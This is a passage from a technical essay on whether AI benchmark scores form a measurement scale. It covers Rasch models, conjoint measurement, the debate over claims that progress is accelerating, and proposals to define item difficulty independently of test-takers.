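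Even then, the ten runs disagreed about where to place the human levels. Four put the leading systems still below the average person in abstract reasoning, and six put them above. Both groups fit the scores equally well. The analysis is good evidence against putting people and AI systems on one scale, but it does not show precisely where people belong on the other four.

### Do the links to old systems hold?

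A scale that covers several years also relies on its benchmarks measuring the same thing throughout. IQ tests are a human precedent. In 1984 James Flynn linked older and newer tests by collecting studies in which the same people had taken both. People usually scored higher against the older test's norms. Flynn concluded that average American scores had risen by almost 14 points between 1932 and 1978, and researchers now call such gains the Flynn effect.

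Wicherts and colleagues (2004) examined whether these gains reflected only a rise in the abilities the tests were meant to measure. If so, two people of equal ability from different generations should have the same expected score on each part of a test. They compared generations on five intelligence tests, including the Danish military test Prien had developed with Rasch's help, and found that none met this condition. Scores on some parts had changed by more or less than a rise in the underlying abilities could explain. People may well have become more able, but the gain in IQ points does not measure how much.

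AI benchmarks can change in this way within a year or two, because their questions may leak into training data or developers may train systems on similar tasks. Epoch AI acknowledges that such optimization can inflate scores, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight systems do more of it. Tools can also distort the link between two benchmarks. Suppose a system takes an old benchmark without tools and a new one with tools that raise its ability by one logit. If the tester treats it as the same system both times, the new benchmark will look one logit easier than it is.

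In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) directly tested the links between older and newer systems. To measure how fast the price of AI falls at a fixed level of ability, Zhu built an ability scale from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks, taken from Epoch AI's collection. Ten of the benchmarks served as anchors because they had enough scores from systems released both before and after July 2024.

Zhu then checked whether systems of equal estimated ability but different release years scored differently on each anchor. They did on six of the nine anchors that the test could cover. Leaked questions would explain this, but so could changes in how developers train systems. Comparing systems released before and after each benchmark's publication would reveal more about leaks, but Zhu could not do this for seven of the ten anchors because they were older than nearly all the systems.

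Zhu also rebuilt the scale without the six suspect anchors. This hardly changed the ranking of systems, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions, but it did change the distances between systems.

| How Zhu treated errors in the ability estimates | Yearly fall in price, all ten anchors | Yearly fall in price, six anchors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored them | 59% | 32% |
| Used the method chosen in advance | 40% | 29% |

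The change in the second row is small enough to be due to chance. But the first row shows that a conclusion about the rate of change can depend heavily on a few old benchmarks even when the ranking does not. A claim that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index has accelerated also depends on distances along the scale, so suspect links are a bigger problem for that claim than for the ranking of the systems. Zhu's scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with Epoch's index, but the test did not cover Epoch's index.

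Testing new systems on old benchmarks would help fill the gaps in the table. Most of the benchmarks that define the older question-answering skill in the four-skill index have no results from systems released after mid-2024. But the answers to old benchmarks may have leaked into the new systems' training data. Running old systems on new benchmarks avoids this risk, because the old systems finished training before the questions existed. The tester would need to include some fairly easy new questions, since a system that scores zero adds almost nothing to the link between benchmarks.

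## Does one point of ability mean the same amount everywhere on the scale?

We can say that progress has sped up only if a five-point gain this year is the same amount of improvement as a five-point gain three years ago. Putting all the benchmarks on one scale doesn't guarantee this.

### Which statements survive a change of numbers

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave psychology its standard list of scale types. The types differ in how we can change the numbers without losing the information they carry. On a ratio scale, such as mass, we can multiply every value by the same positive number, as when we convert kilograms to grams. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, we can also add a constant. On an ordinal scale, such as position on a leaderboard, we can make any change that keeps the order.

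Suppose systems A, B and C have scores of 1, 2 and 4.

| Statement | Original scores: 1, 2, 4 | Multiplied by 10: 10, 20, 40 | Then 30 added: 40, 50, 70 | Original scores squared: 1, 4, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C is ahead of B | true | true | true | true |
| The gap from B to C is twice the gap from A to B | true | true | true | false |
| C's score is twice B's | true | true | false | false |

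The claim about order holds on all three types of scale, the claim about gaps needs at least an interval scale, and the claim about "twice" needs a ratio scale.

The type of scale also depends on what the number is meant to measure. As Stanford AIMS Lab explains, the number of correct answers is on a ratio scale if it is only a count, since 80 correct answers are twice as many as 40. As a measure of ability, the same number is only ordinal until someone fits a model that supports a stronger type of scale. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists a capability score from item response theory as a hypothetical example of an interval scale. Researchers disagree about whether real scores of this kind qualify.

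### The same predictions from a stretched scale

The Rasch model seems to settle the matter, because a gap of one logit always multiplies the odds of success by 2.72. But we can replace every ability and every difficulty with its exponential and rewrite the formula to match:

P = stretched ability / (stretched ability + stretched difficulty)

| System | Ability in logits | Stretched ability | Chance on an item of difficulty 0 (stretched: 1) | Chance on an item of difficulty 2 (stretched: 7.4) |
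|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 50% | 12% |
| Q | 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 27% |
| R | 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 50% |

Q is halfway between P and R in logits, but on the stretched scale it is 1.7 above P and 4.7 below R. Both scales predict the same chance of a correct answer for every system on every item, so no set of answers could be evidence for one scale over the other. Rasch used the stretched form when he multiplied ability by easiness.

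We could stretch the scale in any other way that keeps the order, as long as we adjusted the response curves to compensate. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) cites work by Frederic Lord from 1975 for this point, and notes that some researchers nevertheless defend statements about odds. Whichever scale we use, R's odds exceed Q's by the same factor as Q's exceed P's. But we can't tell from the answers that equal factors in the odds are equal amounts of ability.

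### Trading ability against difficulty

Physical quantities such as length avoid this problem because we can combine them. Two one-metre rods laid end to end are as long as a two-metre rod, which gives "twice as long" a meaning that does not depend on any formula. We have no similar way to combine the abilities of two systems. In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey published conjoint measurement, a theory that does not require combining quantities in this way. It applies when two factors together produce a result, as ability and difficulty produce a chance of success.

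The idea is to measure steps in one factor by steps in the other. In the table above, P has a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 0, Q on an item of difficulty 1, and R on an item of difficulty 2. The same increase in difficulty therefore offsets the gap in ability from P to Q and the gap from Q to R, which is a reason to call the two gaps equal.

It works only if the trade-offs are consistent across the whole table. Single cancellation requires that the systems rank in the same order on every item, and that the items rank in the same order for every system. The table must also satisfy double cancellation, which we can test with three systems and three items. In this made-up example, the entries are true chances of success.

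| System | Hard item | Medium item | Easy item |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| L | 20% | 45% | 80% |
| M | 60% | 70% | 90% |

M beats L and L beats K on every item, and every system finds the items equally ordered, so single cancellation holds. Now compare a weaker system on an easier item with a stronger system on a harder one:

1. K does better on the medium item (30%) than L does on the hard one (20%). The step from hard to medium is therefore larger than the step in ability from K to L.
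2. L does better on the easy item (80%) than M does on the medium one (70%). The step from medium to easy is therefore larger than the step from L to M.
3. Adding these together, the step from hard to easy must be larger than the step from K to M, so K should do better on the easy item than M does on the hard one.

But K solves the easy item 50% of the time and M solves the hard one 60% of the time. If the chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, no set of abilities and difficulties can produce this table. Rescaling the percentages while keeping their order doesn't help, because the argument depends only on that order. If M solved the hard item 40% of the time instead, there would be no contradiction.

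Larger tables have to pass further tests of the same kind. The theory also assumes that ability and difficulty are finely graded and that no step is infinitely larger than another. If all this holds, abilities and difficulties lie on interval scales with a common unit. The stretched version would still work, but its abilities and difficulties would combine by division instead of subtraction. With subtraction, steps in ability are equal if equal changes in difficulty offset them.

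### Does fitting the Rasch model prove it?

The Rasch model has the form that conjoint measurement requires, since it subtracts difficulty from ability and turns the result into a probability. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) argued that the model is a practical version of the theory and that it yields interval scales when it holds. *Additivity in Psychological Measurement* (Wright, 1985) claimed that the model makes "fundamental measurement" possible, the kind that physicists have for length.

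Perline and his co-authors checked two data sets. One covered 490 people released on parole in the United States and had nine yes-or-no items on matters such as employment and earlier convictions. The other came from a test that Rasch had given to 1,094 Danish recruits. For each total score, the researchers calculated the share of people who passed each item, then looked for violations of double cancellation.

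| | Parole data | Danish test |
|---|---|---|
| Violations among testable comparisons | 24% | 11% |
| Correlation of Rasch abilities with those from a freely chosen curve | 0.997 | 0.990 |

The violation rates come from the more demanding direction of the test. The other direction produced almost no violations, because the result there follows from the order of the people and items alone. An earlier study of loudness had found rates between 0.2% and 2.6%, so even the Danish test looks imperfect by comparison. Some of the violations could be due to chance, but the researchers could not tell how many. Rasch had also pooled 16 items into seven groups, which gave the Danish data an advantage by reducing noise.

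The abilities in the second row agreed almost perfectly even for the parole data, which violated double cancellation more than twice as often. A high correlation between two ways of calculating abilities is therefore poor evidence for an interval scale. The check is also partly circular because, as Perline and colleagues acknowledge, treating everyone with the same total score as equally able is justified only if the Rasch model holds.

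The psychologist Joel Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, argues that testers assume abilities are quantities, never seriously test the assumption, and overlook that they have made it. He partly blames Stevens's definition of measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules. Under that definition, almost any scoring counts as measurement, so testers don't have to ask whether abilities are quantities.

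An attribute can have an order without having amounts. Michell shows that we can't use many comparisons to tell whether an attribute has amounts or only an order. For example, we expect a strong test-taker on an easy item to do better than a weak one on a hard item, whether or not ability is a quantity. Only comparisons like those in the table of K, L and M, where the stronger test-taker gets the harder item and the weaker one gets the easier item, give information about distance.

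### The Rasch paradox

Michell also points to a strange feature of the Rasch model. In most sciences, removing error makes a measurement more precise. In the Rasch model, removing all randomness would destroy the measurement, because each system would then always solve the items below its ability and always fail those above it.

| System | Ability | Chances on items of difficulty 0, 2 and 4 | Results with the randomness removed |
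|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 73%, 27%, 5% | solves, fails, fails |
| V | 2.1 | 89%, 52%, 13% | solves, solves, fails |
| W | 3.9 | 98%, 87%, 48% | solves, solves, fails |

With randomness, the success rates show that W is further from V than V is from U, but without it V and W have identical results. An extra item of difficulty 3 would show that W is ahead, but not by how much. We would learn only the order of the systems and items, however many items we added. Psychologists call this pattern a Guttman scale, after Louis Guttman.

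Michell compares this to an astronomer who sees planets around a star through a haze. If the planets vanished when the haze cleared, the astronomer would conclude that the haze had produced them. Likewise, he argues, distances that exist only in the presence of error need other evidence. In an earlier paper, *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004), Michell argues more technically that all the information about distance comes from the shape the model assumes for the error, which is the part testers know least about.

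Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, defended item response theory against an earlier version of this critique. They concede that nobody can test directly whether an ability is a quantity, because a model also assumes a single ability, a certain response curve and independence between items, and researchers can only test all these assumptions together. But they argue that scientists generally have to test hypotheses in combination, and that testers often reject models that don't fit.

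They also deny that a quantity has to pass double cancellation. Very able people might fail an item because they look for a more complicated answer than the tester intended. The curves could then break the rules of conjoint measurement even if intelligence were a real quantity and the item still provided some information about it. On this view, double cancellation is a useful check on some models, but measurement is possible without it.

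Michell replies that testing assumptions together does not excuse ignoring one of them. In the textbooks he examined, writers who discuss a poor fit blame the items, the number of abilities or the independence assumption, but never the assumption that ability is a quantity. Testers then discard the items that fit badly. He also cites sets of items that fit the Rasch model even though they were built from a purely ordinal theory of child development.

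I think this last point is his strongest evidence, because it means the model can fit well even when there is no reason to believe the units are equal. Borsboom and Mellenbergh are right, though, that a failed test would not prove that ability has no amounts. The paradox doesn't prove that either. It shows that right and wrong answers carry information about distance only when they are partly random.

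The two sides later moved somewhat closer. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) accepts that fitting a Rasch model does not automatically achieve conjoint measurement, but maintains that it could in principle. In *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, Michell (2014) still considers the paradox real, but sees a significant role for conjoint measurement alongside item response models.

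### A test that works better on AI systems

Perline and his co-authors grouped people by total score because they couldn't give one person the same item many times and get independent answers. A tester can do this with an AI system that keeps no memory of earlier attempts, and so can fill each cell of the table with a measured success rate. Stanford AIMS Lab argues that this lets testers check whether the scale is an interval scale instead of assuming it is.

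In the table of K, L and M, the contradiction depends on the difference between 50% and 60%. With 100 attempts per cell, that difference has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 attempts per cell, the standard error is about 2 points, but the nine cells would take 9,000 runs. That is practical for short questions but not for tasks that take an agent hours.

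With a larger table, a tester can fit the following model:

chance of success = *F*(ability − difficulty)

Here *F* can be any curve that never falls as ability rises, and the same curve applies to every item. If this model fits well and the Rasch model does not, only the shape of the Rasch curve was wrong, and ability is still on an interval scale. If even the best *F* leaves errors too large to be due to chance, the systems and items have no common unit. The cause may be faulty items, unequal discriminations or several distinct abilities. The ranking of the systems can still hold if they come in the same order on every item.

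A pass would apply only to the systems and items in the table. A tester could force a pass by deleting items, just as they could force a good fit to the Rasch model, and neither result would show that the items measure the intended ability. Michell considers even a well-designed test of this kind second best because it still looks for quantity in the pattern of errors. He would prefer a theory that explained why one item requires, say, exactly twice as much ability as another.

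Success rates of 0% and 100% cause a more practical problem. They are common, as GPT-5's results on METR's tasks showed, and they produce ties that give little information about distance. Testers can also adjust how random a system's answers are with a setting called temperature. At the lowest setting, a system gives nearly the same answer every time, which pushes its success rates towards 0% and 100%. This is close to the situation in Michell's paradox, and it means the gap between two systems in logits may depend partly on their settings.

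### When "progress doubled" depends on the scale

Most charts of AI progress plot a score against the date, and readers check whether the line bends. The choice of items can cause a bend. Suppose the best system gains two logits every year, and two benchmarks contain the same two kinds of item in different proportions. The easier kind has a difficulty of 1 and the harder kind a difficulty of 5.

| Year | Ability | Benchmark with 80% easier items | Benchmark with 80% harder items |
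|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 22% | 6% |
| 2 | 2 | 59% | 18% |
| 3 | 4 | 82% | 41% |
| 4 | 6 | 94% | 78% |

Progress across the same systems appears to slow down on one benchmark and speed up on the other. Converting the scores to a fitted ability scale removes this distortion, but the result depends on the assumed response curve. The Epoch Capabilities Index lets benchmarks have different slopes, so it doesn't have the common unit that conjoint measurement requires. Its equal steps come from the assumption that every benchmark follows an S-shaped curve of the same basic form.

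The same question applies to METR's time horizons. A time horizon is on a ratio scale, so it is meaningful to say that one has doubled, but that doesn't mean ability has doubled. METR's estimate rose from 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to a very uncertain 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If every hour represented the same amount of ability, this increase would be larger than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5. If every doubling did instead, it would be much smaller than the earlier progress, at 1.2 doublings compared with 6.5 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

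There are arguments for measuring ability in hours and for using the logarithm of hours. Employers pay for work by the hour, so hours may be closer to economic value. But METR's formula for success uses the logarithm of time, and few people would say that someone who needs ten times as long to solve a problem has a tenth of the ability. Progress can look explosive or steady depending on which scale is used. If time horizons go from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8 and 16 in successive years, the gain in hours doubles each year, but on a logarithmic scale progress is steady at one doubling per year.

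Claims of acceleration on the Epoch index are open to the same objection. Suppose the best score rose by 10 points a year until 2024 and by 19 points a year afterwards. The rate nearly doubled, and choosing a different zero or unit for the scale would not change that. But if a point above the 2024 level represented only about half as much ability as a point below it, progress in ability would have been steady.

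Critics of these charts have suggested that recent benchmarks could exaggerate the differences between new systems. Benchmark designers try to distinguish between the systems available at the time, and many benchmarks released from 2024 on reward the step-by-step reasoning that new systems were trained to do. METR's suite also combines very short tasks with longer ones that take many steps, so a similar distortion could affect both measures. This explanation is unproven, but it makes the agreement between the two trends weaker evidence of a real acceleration.

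| Claim | Does it survive if we stretch the scale but keep the order? |
|---|---|
| System B is more able than system A | yes |
| Developer Y reached developer X's level eight months later | yes |
| The latest gain was twice as large as the one before | no |
| Ability now rises twice as fast per year as it used to | no |
| System B is twice as able as system A | no |

An interval scale would be enough for the third and fourth claims. The last claim requires a ratio scale, which neither the Rasch model nor the Epoch index provides.

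Some comparisons of speed don't depend on how the scale is spaced. If developer X took 12 months to go from an index score of 140 to 150 and developer Y took six, Y covered that range twice as fast, however we stretch the scale between those two points. We can't compare the frontier's earlier and later speeds this way, because the best score achieved by any system passes through each range only once. For any record of its rise, we can find one scale on which progress was steady and another on which it accelerated, both of which keep the scores in the same order. A claim that the frontier has sped up therefore needs a justification for the scale as well as data.

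## Can difficulty be defined without asking who was tested?

The scales described so far derive item difficulty from the results of particular people or AI systems. Some researchers have tried to define difficulty from the item itself, so that the scale wouldn't change when new systems are tested. Each proposal avoids depending on the tested group but depends on something else that someone has to choose, such as a rubric, a human population or a programming language.

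The ADeLe Team, which developed the first of these proposals, argues that groups of AI systems change too quickly to serve as a reference. If every system of one generation has a capability, or if none has it, it explains none of the differences between them, so a statistical analysis of their results will miss it. Three analyses of language models found one, two and three underlying capabilities, respectively. The team attributes the disagreement mostly to changes in the systems tested and to a narrow choice of benchmarks.

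### Rating what an item demands

The team's alternative is a set of 18 written rubrics, which Lexin Zhou and colleagues present in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Eleven cover skills such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual an item is and how long it takes. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5+, with three example tasks per level. An AI system, GPT-4o, reads the rubric and an item and assigns the item's demand level. The rubrics themselves include these examples:

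| Item | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|
| Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away. Where will Sally look for it? | Understanding other minds: 4 | Quantitative reasoning: 0 |
| Every A is a B, at least one B is a C, no C is a D, and every D is an E. How are A and E related? | Logical reasoning: 4 | Understanding other minds: 0 |
| Cut a 2019-sided polygon along 2019 given diagonals. What is the smallest possible number of pieces? | Logical reasoning: 5+ | Spatial reasoning: 1 |

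The polygon gets a low spatial rating because the rubric counts only the spatial reasoning that a solution can't do without.

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 systems on 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. To measure a system's ability on one rubric, they grouped the items by their level on that rubric, leaving out any item with a higher demand on another rubric. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the system's success rate at each level and defined its ability as the level where the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight system from 2024, had an ability of 4.3 on knowledge of natural science.

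The system's average score on the items behind that estimate was 62%. If a tester added 500 copies of each of the 699 items at level 5, the average would fall below 40%. The estimated ability would still be 4.3, because the curve depends on the success rate at each level, not on how many items the level contains. Testing a stronger system wouldn't change it either, since the fit uses only one system's answers.

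A rubric can also rate an item that nobody has tried yet, whereas an ordinary Rasch calibration needs results first. To test whether the ratings predict success, the researchers trained a simple program for each system, using each item's 18 ratings and a number for how hard its answer is to guess. They compared it with one program that used a numerical summary of the item's words and another built by training a language model on the full text. The table shows how often each program gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen item the system got right than to a randomly chosen item it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5.

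| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Summary of the words | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The ratings predicted success no better than the language model on familiar tasks, but they did better on unfamiliar ones. On new benchmarks, their predicted probabilities were also closer to the actual success rates, with an average error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 11 and 12. Predictions were worse for the strongest systems. For o1, the prediction score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, partly because the collection had few items hard enough to challenge it.

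Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a general audience, puts the method's accuracy on new tasks at about 88% for systems such as GPT-4o. That number probably comes from the measure in the table, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. The measure isn't the share of correct predictions.

These results are good evidence that the ratings capture much of what makes items hard for AI systems. They provide little evidence about the spacing of the levels, because each program learned from its system's own results how much a step from one level to the next matters.

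### What the ratings depend on

The ratings depend on the wording of the rubrics and on how GPT-4o applies them. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 items per rubric, with three people rating each item. Their agreement with one another was 0.83 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good, and GPT-4o's agreement with the levels they settled on after discussion was 0.86. But the raters were testing their own rubrics. They also reported that some of the hardest items were beyond their expertise, so the check is weakest at the top of the scale, where developers of new systems most need it.

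Changing the rater could also move the scale. If a newer system rated every item one level lower, every ability would drop by one level, much as re-centring moves the zero of a Rasch scale. If it lowered only some of the ratings, the abilities would change by different amounts. A tester who wants to compare systems over several years has to keep the rubrics and the rater fixed, or rate the old items again.

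The choice of items also depended on existing AI systems. The researchers included a benchmark only if systems at about the level of GPT-4 scored below 75% on it, and they dropped items on which two AI graders disagreed. This selection doesn't change an item's rating, but it affects which items represent each level.

The scale also has a ceiling, because the rubrics stop at 5+ and the best of the 15 systems still solved a fair number of items at that level. To estimate where the success of these systems would fall to one half, Zhou and colleagues assume that every system fails completely at an imaginary level 20, and they give this assumption half of the total weight in the fit. Ability estimates above 5 therefore depend a lot on this assumption. They propose a second set of rubrics that would divide the 5+ items into levels from 5 to 10+.

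They also intend the levels to form a ratio scale, on which level 4 demands twice as much as level 2. They interpret this to mean that doubling an item's level halves the log-odds of success. The curves they fit don't have this property. With a slope of 1, a system of ability 4 has log-odds of 3 at level 1, 2 at level 2 and 0 at level 4, so neither doubling halves the log-odds.

To make a level mean roughly the same thing on every rubric, the researchers used a rule of thumb that each step up should leave about a tenth as many people able to solve the item. So the rubrics still refer to a population, although nobody had tested that population.

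### All of humanity as the reference group

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, turn this rule into a definition. An item's level depends on the share of the world's population that would solve it under exam conditions:

level = −log(share of all people who would succeed)

With logarithms to base 10, each level is ten times rarer than the one before.

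| People who would succeed | Level |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 |

Claims that an AI system has reached "human level" often rest on a comparison with a small group of students or online workers. Defining an item's level by the share of all people who would solve it avoids this problem. Suppose 60% of a group of students solve an item, but only 6% of all people would. The students' results alone would put its level at 0.2, but its true level is 1.2.

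The definition still has a reference group, although a very large one. Item levels would also change over time, since better schooling would lower many of them. With about eight billion people alive, the highest possible finite level is 9.9, for an item that exactly one person can solve. Problems that nobody can solve would all have an infinite level, so the scale can't rank them by difficulty.

Nobody has given a test to a random sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues use AI systems to estimate how such a sample would score. They start from published results on school and reasoning tests. The prompt contains the item, its answer, a description of the people who took it and their success rate. The system then estimates the success rate for the whole world, allowing for differences in age, education, language and health, and for how much people forget after leaving school.

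The researchers could check only a smaller step of the same kind. They gave five AI systems the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or people from one country, and asked for the rate among everyone who took that test. The tests included ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, and TIMSS, an international study of school mathematics and science.

| | ICAR | TIMSS |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the AI estimates | 3–4 percentage points | 12–16 percentage points |
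| Correlation of the AI estimates with the true rates | 0.92–0.98 | 0.5–0.7 |
| Correlation of the unadjusted subgroup rates with the true rates (average over subgroups) | 0.95 | 0.83 |

On ICAR, the AI estimates were more accurate than the subgroup rates, which were off by about 7 points on average. On TIMSS, the subgroup rates alone ranked the items by difficulty better than the AI estimates did.

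An error of 12 percentage points matters most for hard items. If the true rate is 50% and the estimate is 62%, the level is wrong by only 0.1, but if the true rate is 3% and the estimate is 15%, it is wrong by 0.7.

I think this is the weakest part of the proposal. The subgroups belonged to the samples whose results the AI systems had to estimate, which made the task easier. Going from pupils in some countries to all living adults and children is a much larger step, and Romero and colleagues acknowledge that errors grow with cultural distance. The estimates are a useful first guess, but the highest levels depend on success rates that are too low to measure in most test samples.

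The researchers also used their estimates to check the 18 rubrics. If a tenth as many people could solve items at each successive level, the base of the logarithm would be 10 on every rubric. The fitted bases ranged from about 1 to about 32.

| Group of rubrics | Fitted base | How many times fewer people succeed two levels higher |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 32 | about 1,000 |
| Attention | 17 | about 290 |
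| Metacognition | 6.7 | 45 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 26 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1 | no fewer |

All the values in the last column would be 100 if the rubrics worked as intended. For understanding other minds, items at higher levels came out easier for people, probably because there were very few of them. The steps on the rubrics may be uneven, or the AI estimates may be wrong, and we can't tell which from these data. Either way, a system with an ability of 4 in knowledge and 3 in attention isn't necessarily better at knowledge than at attention.

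Romero and colleagues anticipate the objection that measuring intelligence by reference to people is circular. They answer that we could define a unit of length as the average human foot and then use it to measure other things, including feet. This is a fair defence of the unit. But switching from feet to metres doesn't change which of two planks is longer, whereas switching from people to an AI system can change which of two tasks is harder, as it did with mazes and arithmetic.

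### The length of the shortest solution

José Hernández-Orallo, a co-author of both papers, had earlier looked for a definition that refers to no test-takers at all. He bases an item's difficulty on the shortest and fastest computer program that solves it:

difficulty = smallest value of (length of the program in bits + log₂ of its running time in steps)

Suppose two programs solve the same task.

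| Program | Length | Running time | Length + log₂(time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short but slow | 20 bits | 1,024 steps | 30 |
| Longer but fast | 25 bits | 8 steps | 28 |

If no other program does better, the difficulty is 28. Leonid Levin described a search method in 1973 in which a computer tries all possible programs, giving a program half as much time for each extra bit of length. A difficulty of 28 means that this search needs roughly 2²⁸ steps, or about 270 million, to find the second program and run it. Each additional unit of difficulty doubles the number of steps.

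Hernández-Orallo used a version of this idea in the late 1990s to build a test of letter series, and he could calculate the difficulty of each series before anyone took the test. The series "a, d, g, j" continues with "m" and has a difficulty of 9. The series "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" continues with "g" and has a difficulty of 12, because it alternates between two rules.

The definition is harder to apply to ordinary benchmark items. A program that only prints "yes" solves any yes-or-no question whose answer is yes, including one that mathematicians have failed to answer for a century. To rule out such programs, the definition has to require a program either to solve a whole class of items or to explain the data, as in the letter series. And for a task such as repairing a large piece of software, nobody can find the shortest solution or prove that a given one is the shortest.

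The length of a program also depends on the language. The letter series are simple partly because the language has a built-in instruction for moving to the next letter. A well-known theorem limits this effect. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other with a translator of fixed length, so changing the language changes the length of the shortest program by at most the translator's length. But if the translator is 500 bits long, two items with difficulties of 9 and 12 in one language could still swap order in another.

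Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used program length in a different way in their 2007 definition of universal intelligence. They imagine an agent that acts in every computable environment and receives rewards, and they give more weight to simpler environments:

intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−*K*) × expected total reward

*K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the weight. *K* measures the complexity of the environment's rules, which can differ from the difficulty of doing well. Go is a hard game with short rules. An environment with long rules is easy if it rewards every action.

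The choice of language matters even more here. Agent P might earn a reward of 1 in one environment and nothing in another, while agent Q does the opposite.

| Language | Length of environment 1 | Length of environment 2 | P's score | Q's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 bits | 15 bits | 1/32 | 1/32,768 |
| Second | 15 bits | 5 bits | 1/32,768 | 1/32 |

P is about a thousand times as intelligent as Q in one language and a thousandth as intelligent in the other, although neither agent has changed.

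In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter proved that the full definition has the same problem. They constructed reference machines, which serve as the languages for describing environments, in which a short program describes an environment that rewards one way of acting and gives no further reward after any departure from it. An agent that always acts that way can get close to the maximum score when the test uses such a machine. AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, gets the highest possible score when the test uses the machine it was designed for, but it can score close to the minimum with another machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that this measure of intelligence is subjective.

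Their machines are contrived, and a tester could reasonably insist on a simple, widely used language. The tester would still have to choose the language, since no theorem determines which one is right, but the choice would at least be stable because a programming language doesn't become more capable every few months.

### Difficulty relative to what a system already knows

François Chollet argues that the difficulty of a task should depend on who attempts it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, from 2019, he points out that developers can buy high skill at almost any task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A high score then shows how well they prepared the system, and may not show that it can handle anything new. His measure of generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the system's starting knowledge and training examples don't supply:

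generalization difficulty = missing bits / bits in the shortest solution

The missing bits are the extra information needed to write the solution, given the system's state before training and the shortest program that does best on the training examples. If the shortest solution has 1,000 bits, the task has a difficulty of 0.1 for a system that lacks 100 of them and 0.8 for a system that lacks 800. Chollet counts a system as more intelligent if it becomes skilled at tasks of high generalization difficulty with little prior knowledge and experience.

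On this definition, the measurement is meant to capture how difficulty varies between systems. The Rasch model assigns each item one difficulty for every system, which would hide the difference between solving a new problem and recalling a practised one. That difference may not matter to a buyer who only wants to know whether a system can do a job, but it matters more to someone who wants to predict how the system will do on tasks unlike those in its training.

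Nobody can calculate the missing bits for a system trained on much of the internet, and the number again depends on the programming language. Chollet's original ARC puzzles are a practical substitute. They rely on knowledge that people acquire early in life, such as counting and the idea of an object, and each puzzle has its own rule. This makes comparisons between people and AI systems fairer only if the systems have not practised heavily on similar puzzles.

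### Predicting text

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that AI developers compare their models by perplexity instead of test questions. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists logarithms of perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These values don't depend on how other models perform, but they do depend on the text, which was OpenAI's internal source code, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*. Perplexity also doesn't measure the difficulty of any particular task, and it leaves out what a system gains by reasoning at length before it answers. A developer could lower a model's perplexity by training it on more text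 of the same kind, even if the model became no better at anything else. To compare their models this way, developers would have to agree on a text that none of the models had seen in training and keep it out of later models' training data.

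## How should two AI systems be compared on a difficulty scale?

On any scale, the choice of test items affects how precisely two systems can be compared, and sometimes which one comes out ahead.

### Which items are informative

We learn most about a system's ability from an item when the result is a coin toss. If a system solves an item 98% of the time, we expect the success in advance and learn almost nothing when it happens. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which in the Rasch model is

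information = P × (1 − P)

where P is the system's chance of success. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) derives the formula from the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. If local independence holds, the information from different items adds up, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total.

| Distance between system and item | Chance of success on an easier item | Information per item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.2 logits |
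|---|---|---|---|
| 0 logits | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 1 logit | 73% | 0.197 | 127 |
| 2 logits | 88% | 0.105 | 238 |
| 3 logits | 95% | 0.045 | 553 |
| 4 logits | 98% | 0.018 | 1,415 |

If the items are 4 logits too easy or too hard for a system, the tester needs about 14 times as many items as when their difficulty matches the system's ability, for the same precision.

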